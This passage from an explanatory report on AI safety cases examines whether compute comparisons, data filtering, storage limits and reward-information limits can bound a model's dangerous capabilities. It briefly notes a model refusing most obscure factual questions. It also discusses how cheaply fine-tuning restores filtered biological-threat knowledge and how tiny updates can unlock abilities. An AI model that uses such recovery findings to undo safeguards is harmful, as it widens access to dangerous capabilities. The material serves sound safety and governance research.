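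A developer can reduce most of these errors by giving the older model the new fine-tuning, tools and thinking time too. If it still lacks the dangerous ability, newer post-training is no longer a reason to expect more from the planned model. Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often benefit more from such techniques, so using a larger reference model makes this a fairly demanding test. But the developer can't test techniques that don't exist yet, so it would have to repeat the test for as long as people use the new model.

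### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The last row of the table describes an early case. Microsoft researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 many complex questions and fine-tuned Orca, a model with 13 billion weights, to imitate their detailed explanations. Davidson and colleagues estimate that Orca's pretraining took about 8 × 10²² FLOP and the fine-tuning about 2 × 10²¹. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, although ChatGPT was probably trained with about ten times as much compute.

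Distillation makes a model's own training compute an unreliable guide to its ability, because the student also benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. Orca's total excludes the compute used to train GPT-4, whose outputs it learned from. That compute is commonly estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 250 times Orca's total.

Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger "teacher" model that generated its data. Neither choice gives a sound comparison. Without the teacher's compute, the figure understates the small model's ability. Including it puts Orca, a distilled model, at more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which greatly overstates what Orca can do. Almost any distilled model would then exceed the reference model's compute, so the relative bound could never rule out dangerous capabilities in it.

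It would make more sense to use the teacher as the reference. Davidson and colleagues point out that this kind of fine-tuning cannot improve the largest models, since it needs a better model to learn from. If thorough tests show that the teacher lacks a dangerous ability, a student that only imitates it will probably lack it too. The developer would have to know every teacher and be sure that nobody trained the student further by other means. This can be hard to know even for well-known models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, learned partly from a version of the reasoning model R1 built on the earlier DeepSeek-V2.5.

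Along with better data and methods, distillation also helps abilities spread quickly from large models to small ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that any ability that appears in the leading models will be widely available within a year in open models that can run on a personal computer. A developer planning a small model should therefore compare it with the leading models of a year ago, because the small models of that time are too weak a reference even if they used similar training compute.

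### Testing in steps

AI companies use a related argument to decide when to test again. They test a model, allow a limited increase in effective compute, and then repeat the tests. The argument is that if the last tested model was far enough below the danger level, a small increase in compute should not be enough to reach it. This is not strictly a relative bound, because the newer model may be more capable than the tested one.

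METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the rules of twelve companies as of December 2025. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had built up. Naver, a South Korean company, aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Microsoft checked for progress in post-training at least every six months. OpenAI's rules also covered distilled models with unexpectedly large increases in capability.

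The time limit is needed because effective compute can grow while training budgets stay the same. If algorithmic progress alone triples effective compute each year, a fourfold increase takes about 15 months. At 16 times a year, Scher's median, it takes six months, and at 60 times, about four. Anthropic chose a calendar interval for post-training improvements because it had no metric that could measure them more precisely.

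A fourfold step is not automatically safe. GPT-3 and Chinchilla showed no sign of the ability measured by the Word in Context test, but PaLM beat chance on it with about five times as much compute. A developer would need evidence that the dangerous ability does not appear so abruptly, and Anthropic found this hard to provide. Its first policy, from 2023, included a buffer meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. According to the update log for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some of its tests also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as a chain of thought or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk at the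 time, but stepwise testing depends most on a reliable buffer and adequate elicitation.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, gives a central place to Risk Reports, in which the company assesses its models' capabilities, the possible threats and its safeguards together. The policy still uses effective compute in an example of ordinary progress, where tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

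### Presuming that a weaker model is safe

Comparison is most useful to companies that are well behind the leaders, since stronger models than theirs have already been through testing and public use. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a sample policy for such companies. It lets a developer presume that a model is safe from catastrophic risk if the model meets three conditions:

- Its general test scores are below those of the leading models of early 2024.
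- It does substantially worse than those models and human experts on inexpensive tests of dangerous skills, such as questions about laboratory protocols.
- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the company must run more intensive tests and repeat them after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months. METR leaves each company to fill in the exact scores. G42, an Emirati company, similarly presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on the relevant public tests than another organisation's model that is definitely below that threshold.

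The EU has comparable rules in its Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* explains that the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that chapter, sets out when a company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

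The reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared in 2025 or have completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which in practice favours its own models. The new model must not create any materially different risk scenario, and it must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The two models must also have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The company must include a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

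The developer of a model with this status need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The developer can also claim an exemption from independent external testing, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

These rules compare test scores rather than training compute, so they avoid the uncertainty about algorithmic progress. If better methods or distillation have made a small model unusually capable, its scores should reveal it. But a company can only get those scores once it has at least partly trained the model, so they cannot show in advance that a run is safe. Before training, METR's sample policy requires companies that have reached the frontier to use test results and scaling laws to argue that the next increase in scale will not take a model past a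 danger threshold without the necessary safeguards. A third party must approve this argument, which relies on the predictions that Anthropic could not make with confidence.

The EU rules also depend heavily on the reference model. A model that was on sale before the code appeared can serve as the reference without having gone through the elicitation the code now requires, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If the reference later turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought, every model the company cleared by comparison with it comes into doubt. The company then has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped.

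## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer also chooses the dataset before training, which allows a more direct argument than comparing compute. If the dataset contains nothing about making pathogens, the model should learn nothing about making them, however large the run. The developer would not need to forecast a loss or estimate the rate of algorithmic progress.

The argument has three hidden premises:

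- The filter catches every relevant passage.
- The text that remains does not imply what the filter removed.
- Nobody puts the knowledge back later through fine-tuning, a prompt or a search tool.

Researchers have tested these premises mostly on harmless subjects, such as medicine, that stand in for dangerous ones. Filtering has been harder to undo than safeguards added after training, but each premise has failed in at least one experiment.

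### Training a model without the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about biological threats. They first used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and more than 91% of the dataset passed without further checks. They then used a small language model, trained on labelled examples, to find and remove the flagged documents that seemed to be about biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

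The filter for the first 500 billion tokens was stricter and removed every document that the keywords had flagged, about 8% of the total. The second stage ran only for some models and only on the last 50 billion tokens, where it saved harmless biology documents from removal.

Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether a model lacks knowledge, because it can guess some answers from the options alone. On WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and his colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess without seeing the question. They also built a harder version, in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the others. On that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.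 Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge and common sense.

This is good evidence that filtering can keep a subject out of a model of this size. But even the unfiltered model was weak, since the researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the standard questions. And the test covers facts, whereas a novice in a laboratory would need help with practical problems.

### Larger models and leaky filters

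A larger model might learn more from whatever a filter misses. A small leak mattered with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Alec Radford and his colleagues trained it on English documents, but a few contained a sentence or phrase of French, and the model picked up some basic French.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how the effect of filtering changes with scale. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their most thorough method marked medical tokens and replaced them with a blank, so that the model neither read them nor learned to predict them. The rest of the document stayed in the dataset.

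They measured the effect as a slowdown, the compute used in a filtered run divided by the compute an unfiltered run would need to reach the same loss on medical text. This is a compute-equivalent gain in reverse. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 when they removed whole documents and over 7,000 when they removed tokens. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. At 20 tokens per weight, the largest model with tokens removed would have taken about 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, so its medical loss matched that of an unfiltered model trained with less than 5.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answer from the filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

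A developer could use the slowdown to bound a filtered model's knowledge relative to that of an unfiltered model. If the slowdown were still 7,000 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the filtered model would know about as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. With a slowdown of 30, the equivalent would be 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for a fairly knowledgeable model. The trend suggests that the slowdown would be larger at 10²⁵ FLOP, but this extrapolates across a more than 25,000-fold increase in compute.

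The result also depends on how well the filter works. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), written by an international group of experts, warns that the datasets behind leading models are so large that it is hard to ensure all the dangerous material is removed. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Developers often don't publish how much they filtered, which makes it hard to tell why one attempt worked and another failed. Casper and his colleagues also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

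### Putting the knowledge back

The simplest way to restore missing knowledge is to put it in the prompt. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The models lacked the facts but could still use a passage that contained them, so a search tool may supply much of the missing knowledge.

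O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text with a search tool could also read it without the model. This is a fair reply if the person only needs to look up a fact. It is less convincing for a novice who can find a paper but needs the model to explain it.

A further safeguard, circuit breaking, is a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It made the models worse at using relevant text supplied in the prompt. But none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such text.

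Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning alone took more effort. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles restored none of the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking in models that had learned the subject. This supports the idea that filtering leaves a gap in what a model knows, whereas many safeguards applied later only hide the knowledge.

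However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable data and knew how to fine-tune a model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to increase the amount of training needed to relearn the removed knowledge by using some of the removed documents during training. Once every 50 steps, they adjusted the weights to make the model's predictions on those documents worse. The other steps were ordinary training on filtered text, which kept the model useful on other subjects. They again chose medicine as the subject to suppress, then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model had to train on before its loss on such articles fell to that of an unfiltered model.

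A model with about a billion weights needed 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning after filtering alone, and 2.09 million, over 20 times as many, after filtering and suppression. At 113 million weights, suppression had only tripled the number, so it seems to work better in larger models, at least up to a billion weights. But 2.09 million tokens is only about the length of fifteen books. Fine-tuning on them takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an H100 chip running at half speed would perform in about half a minute. Glarou and Jaggi report that fine-tuning undid every method they tested.

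These small numbers are also a reason to worry about incomplete filters. Suppose a billion tokens in a dataset of 10 trillion, or 0.01%, are about a dangerous subject, and the filter catches 99% of them. Ten million tokens remain, almost five times as many as it took to undo the suppression. Scattered through a long training run, they would probably teach the model less than concentrated fine-tuning would, but a developer could not assume that they would teach it nothing.

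### Models of proteins and DNA

Filtering is the most common safeguard for open-weight biological models, which learn from sequences of proteins or DNA much as language models learn from text. Maiwald's team trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, leaving out different sets of viral proteins. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at tasks involving viral proteins and about as good at most others. As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, the effect was greater in larger models. On one task, increasing model size helped a filtered model only 36% as much as an unfiltered one on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

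Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins then restored almost all of the lost capability. The most expensive recovery took between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or $47 to $79 of computing time. The cost rose with the size of the model, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But recovery in these experiments took less than half a percent of the compute used to train the model.

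The table converts the results to FLOP. The entry for *Deep Ignorance* uses the full length of the fine-tuning attack.

| What the researchers withheld | Weights in the model | Fine-tuning to undo it (FLOP) | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on biological threats (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Up to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.06% |
| Viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.25 to 0.42% |
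| Medical text, filtering only (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.0005% |
| Medical text, filtering and suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.01% |

The first and third rows differ by a factor of about 20,000, although both concern language models trained on filtered text. Much of the difference may come from how recovery was tested. *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi used the loss on medical articles, which can fall as soon as a model picks up the articles' vocabulary and style. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, suppressed models whose loss on articles had recovered still did worse on medical questions than models whose training data had only been filtered. A developer who reports how much training recovery takes therefore has to specify which abilities the model had regained by then.

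The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that brief fine-tuning restored some of the missing ability. The recovered ability extended easily to close relatives of the viruses in the fine-tuning data, but much less to distant ones. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) also reported a partial recovery, though the model still performed clearly worse than a specialised tool.

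Wei's team also fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to Evo 2's internal activity without changing the model's weights. On one task, the probe's predictions were about as good as those of a protein model trained on unfiltered data. Some of that accuracy could have come from the examples used to fit the probe. But the same method worked less well on an ordinary language model that had never trained on DNA, so Evo 2 had apparently learned something relevant from the genomes left in its training data.

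The predictions agreed only modestly with laboratory measurements, and Wei and colleagues do not think they amount to a real-world threat. As Maiwald's team notes, there is also no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how much ability the filter removed.

### Facts that no document contains

The protein experiments also suggest that a model can learn some of what a filter removes from the data that is permitted. Maiwald's team fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, so it saw none of the withheld data. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one task with viral proteins, and 33% on a separate set of measurements. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed ahead, so the filter still had an effect.

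Language models can make a similar kind of inference. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave Paris and four other cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving only the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time, without a chain of thought and without any of the statements in the prompt. The models essentially failed when they instead received up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, so the inference seems to have taken place during training.

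In another experiment, each training example showed a single toss of a biased coin. The coin landed heads 70% of the time for some models and 80% for others. The researchers used the probabilities that the models later gave to the two answers to work out which coin each had seen, and were right for 30 of 32 models. Distinguishing the coins with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so the models must have combined evidence from many examples.

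These results do not show that a model could rediscover how to make a pathogen. GPT-3.5 already knew where Paris was and what people eat there, and only had to link a new label to the city. It also had thousands of statements supporting the same answer, whereas the hints in a filtered dataset would be sparse and mixed with irrelevant text. The models did badly on harder tasks, such as identifying a mixture of two mathematical functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety.

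That judgement may not last. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, and both are now old models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes later work in which models inferred what behaviour their fine-tuning was teaching them. Newer models can also reason at length before they answer, which may let them work out a missing fact from textbook principles. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter.

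How much protection remains probably depends on the kind of fact left out of the training data. A capable model may be able to derive a result that general theory implies, but it can't work out by reasoning alone the result of an experiment that could have gone either way. The protein study offers some support for this distinction, because its models mostly needed data on a viral family to predict that family's sequences well.

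### Facts and skills

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien's team suspects that this is why filtering kept out knowledge of biological threats, while other researchers have had less success using it to prevent offensive language or compliance with harmful requests. Producing offensive language, for example, doesn't require rare information. Some models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text even became easier to trick into giving harmful answers after safety training.

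Programming is harder to withhold because the same skill has both good and harmful uses. A developer could remove hacking guides and descriptions of known attacks, but a model that can find mistakes in a program can also find the ones an attacker would exploit. Removing that ability would require removing much of the ordinary code from the dataset, and few customers would want the resulting model. Bengio's group uses coding as its example of the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and Casper's team is unsure whether filtering could separate offensive hacking from defensive security work.

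Even for facts, filtering also removes some knowledge the developer wants to keep. Rathi and Radford's filter slightly reduced their models' knowledge of biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep. A developer who wants to exclude pathogens must decide how much ordinary virology to lose, and that loss would make the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

An argument from missing data therefore works much better for some dangerous capabilities than for others. It might show that a model lacks a particular laboratory recipe, but it is little help in ruling out skills such as planning, persuasion or writing software, which a model learns from almost all of its training data. Harms a model might cause on its own initiative depend mostly on these general skills.

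### A price for recovery

The amounts of fine-tuning in the table were enough to undo each filter, but less might also work. O'Brien's team expects other attacks to work better than the ones it tried. Maiwald's team did not test methods that need fewer resources, such as giving the model examples in the prompt.

The cost of training the missing knowledge back into the model also matters only to people who can change the weights. If a company keeps the weights secure and does not let customers fine-tune the model, outsiders can add knowledge only through prompts and tools. Filtering is valuable then, because no prompt can extract a fact that the model never learned and cannot work out. Filtering would not stop a user from pasting in a paper and asking for an explanation, so the company would still have to monitor what people ask.

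Once the weights are public, an attacker needs data, some skill and a little computing time. Data may be the largest obstacle for language models. The documents and questions behind WMDP, which includes the test used in *Deep Ignorance*, cost over $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien's team thinks a good fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars. For protein models, most of the relevant sequences are already public. Attackers also need less skill than they used to. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how language models can help people remove the safeguards from open biological models, and concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers rather than blocking them.

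In a safety case, a developer could reasonably use such a filter to argue that a novice who only asks a closed model questions will not get a particular set of facts from it. For an open model, the developer would have to argue that nobody with the motive to cause harm will also have the data and a few hours of computing time. Knowledge of the training run cannot establish this, because it is a claim about people.

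## How much information a network can store or receive

A filter limits the data a network is trained on, and the network's size limits how much of that data it can store. The developer chooses that size before training starts. Unlike a forecast from compute, this limit can be calculated by arithmetic, without fitting a trend. A similar calculation gives a limit on how much a model can learn from the rewards in reinforcement learning.

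### The counting argument

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Distinguishing 2ⁿ possibilities takes *n* bits, so ten bits are enough to pick out one book in a library of 1,024.

A network's weights, also called parameters, are numbers that a computer usually stores in 16 bits each. If a network has *P* parameters of *b* bits, there are at most 2^(Pb) different networks of that design. Now suppose that somebody draws up a list of random facts that takes *K* bits to specify. There are 2^K possible lists, and each network can reproduce at most one of them. The chance that any network of this design could reproduce the actual list is therefore at most

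2^(Pb) / 2^K = 2^−(K − Pb)

If the list is only ten bits too long, the chance is below one in a thousand. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* for any model with a finite description, whatever its design or training. Both arguments apply only to facts that a model can't work out from other facts. A model that has learned to add, for example, can answer far more sums than it could store.

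### Fictional people and random strings

Trained networks store much less than 16 bits per parameter. To measure how much, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people and trained models on their biographies. They picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random from fixed lists, so they knew exactly how much information a biography contained. Leaving aside the name, it came to

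log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 48 bits

"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people and used each model's accuracy to calculate the least information it must have stored. Models of many sizes and several designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. When junk text made up seven eighths of the training data, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of 2.

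Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings with no meaning at all. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 per string. The better a model predicts a string, the fewer bits it takes to write the string down with the model's help, since a token that the model gives probability *q* costs −log₂ *q* bits. For *N* strings, the model has therefore memorised

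704 × N − (the sum of −log₂ q over all tokens)

As the researchers added strings, this quantity rose and then levelled off. One model with 6.9 million parameters reached a limit of about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 strings. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

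Morris and his colleagues note that their measurement of 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best possible weights. A developer who wants a proof must therefore assume 16 bits per parameter instead of relying on this observed regularity. The two figures differ by a factor of less than five, which is small compared with the uncertainty in estimates of compute.

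### An encyclopaedia and a manual

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Suppose a novice could cause some harm with the contents of a 100-kilobyte manual. The upper bound is sound, but it is 4,500 times too high to rule out the model storing the manual. It could rule this out only for a model with fewer than about 220,000 parameters, which is far too few for a useful language model.

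Even that comparison treats the manual as a string of random characters. A model already trained on English and chemistry can predict much of the text, so it has to store only the information it cannot predict. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates this information at around one bit per token for typical datasets. A 100-kilobyte manual has roughly 25,000 tokens, so it would need about 3 kilobytes. Technical instructions may be less predictable than most text, but even at three bits per token the manual would need less than 10 kilobytes.

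The bound can rule out harms that require a model to recall a vast amount of information. If a fraud required a model to know 48 bits of biographical detail about each of a billion people, the model would have to store 48 billion bits. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters can store at most 16 billion bits, so no training method could make it reproduce all those details from memory. A search tool could still supply them, as it could supply filtered facts.

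Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Limited storage therefore rules out recall of a collection of facts only if the model is fairly small or the collection is much larger than an encyclopaedia.

Storage is an even weaker limit on skills. When Morris's team trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When given more data than they could hold, they memorised less of each passage and began to learn patterns that also helped on new text. A general method for finding mistakes in programs may take little space and still work on any number of programs. Nobody knows how many bits such a skill requires, so a developer has no minimum to compare with the model's capacity.

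### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

The relation between size and knowledge can also be used to estimate a model's minimum size from the facts it can recall. Most leading companies keep their models' sizes secret, but anyone can ask the models questions. If a model correctly answers many questions about facts it could not have worked out, it must have enough parameters to store those facts.

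Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, such as the year somebody founded a minor museum or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li did not count bits directly. He tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to their scores:

score = α · log₁₀(N) + β

Here *N* is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to a model's score, so a closed model's score gives an estimate of its size.

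When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three. The method has done worse on closed models. The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that Li's code had rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they did not trust either. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised version uses simpler scoring and fewer questions, and gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

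Refusals cause a further error, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. On one of the harder tiers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, whereas the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Li's estimates for models that refuse questions are therefore lower bounds, and cannot be used to show that a model lacks certain knowledge.

Another of Li's findings is more useful for bounding calculations, and it held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran. Among open models of the same size, newer ones knew no more obscure facts than older ones. Over the same period, scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond rose by about two points a month at a fixed size. Algorithmic progress quickly makes compute limits outdated, but so far it has hardly changed how many obscure facts fit into a given number of parameters. A storage limit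 would therefore last longer than a compute limit, if a developer could find a harm that it rules out.

### One bit per attempt

In pretraining, a model can learn something from every token. In the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether its answer was right. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the result carries on average

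H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1% it is 0.08 bits, and at zero the model learns nothing, as happened to the small Qwen model that never produced the desired text. An essay on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast treats these as two separate handicaps:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

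Long attempts reduce the first factor, and a low success rate reduces the second.

John Schulman, who wrote *LoRA Without Regret* with colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a short proof of the limit for policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. After each attempt, the method changes the weights by *S* × *A*. *S* is the direction that would make the same attempt more likely, and depends only on the model and what it wrote. *A*, the advantage, is a single number measuring how much better than average the attempt did. Only *A* depends on the reward, so if *A* can take *B* different values, the update carries at most log₂ *B* bits of information about the reward.

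The total for a whole run is surprisingly small. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each:

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits = 40 kilobytes

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. That makes 5.3 million attempts and at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes.

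Schulman and his colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning should need very few adjustable parameters. They tested this with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The smallest standard version for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits in their maths run. It learned as well as a model whose weights were all trained.

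In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimated that a token carries about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a long reasoning attempt yields at most one bit per 10,000 tokens, and a task that would take a person an hour and a half may yield one bit per million. His best guess was that reinforcement learning makes models very good at what developers train them on but adds little breadth, so new models would surprise their makers less often than GPT-3 and GPT-4 did.

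Ord's hypothesis implies that a developer could expect dangerous abilities mainly in areas close to the training tasks, but he listed reasons to doubt it. Developers can give partial credit, which carries more than one bit, and a bit about whether a plan worked may be more useful than many bits about the wording of an internet comment. Since Ord wrote, pretraining has also begun to improve faster, at least at OpenAI, and those gains can be as broad as earlier ones.

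In a later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to estimate that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute brings the same gain as 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data behind this estimate is thin and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly.

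### What a few bits can unlock

A small amount of information can greatly change what a model does. Ten bits are enough to pick out one book from 1,024, however long the book is. Similarly, rewards can pick out a useful way of working from the many a model learned in pretraining, without supplying the knowledge it draws on.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with about 7.6 billion parameters, but allowed only 13 additional numbers to change. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The model's score on the GSM8K maths problems rose from 76% to 91%. When the researchers instead trained the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions, the score reached only 83%.

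The headline result needs some caution because, in a second set of experiments, the same model already scored 88% on GSM8K before training, which left little room for improvement. Its average over six maths tests, most of them harder, still rose from 40% to 50%, about two thirds of the gain from training every weight. The researchers suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. The Qwen models' pretraining data may also have included similar problems. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many adjustable parameters to reach the same performance. The researchers tested only maths.

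Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater have found a similar effect in other subjects. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes how they compressed the gains from reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model into an update of a few kilobytes, for programming, database queries and general-knowledge questions as well as maths. They also proved that the compressed models would beat the original on new questions of the same kind. Such a small update was harder to find than to store. Training it directly gave clearly worse results than first training a teacher with no limit on its adjustable parameters and then training the small update to imitate it.

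A developer therefore cannot show that a planned run of reinforcement learning is harmless just by calculating that it supplies only 40 kilobytes of information. The developer would also have to show that the model had not already learned the parts of the dangerous ability in pretraining, which can't be determined by counting rewards. The calculation might be enough if the ability depended on a large body of arbitrary facts that were absent from the model's earlier training, since yes-or-no rewards teach such facts very slowly.

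The proof covers only information about the reward. Suppose an agent reads a document during training, repeats some of it in its reasoning and then succeeds at the task. The update makes the whole attempt more likely, including the repeated passages, so the weights may store facts from the document as well as the single bit about success. Schulman also notes that other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as training a model to predict its observations, might extract much more information from each attempt.

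Larger models also seem to need smaller updates to unlock an ability. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family needed fewer adjustable parameters to reach 95% of their best performance on GSM8K. They expect that a handful may be enough to train models with trillions of parameters for many tasks. A 26-byte update is short enough to copy by hand, so if somebody found one that unlocked a dangerous ability in an open model, nobody could realistically stop it from spreading.

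## What is proved about the limits of network architectures

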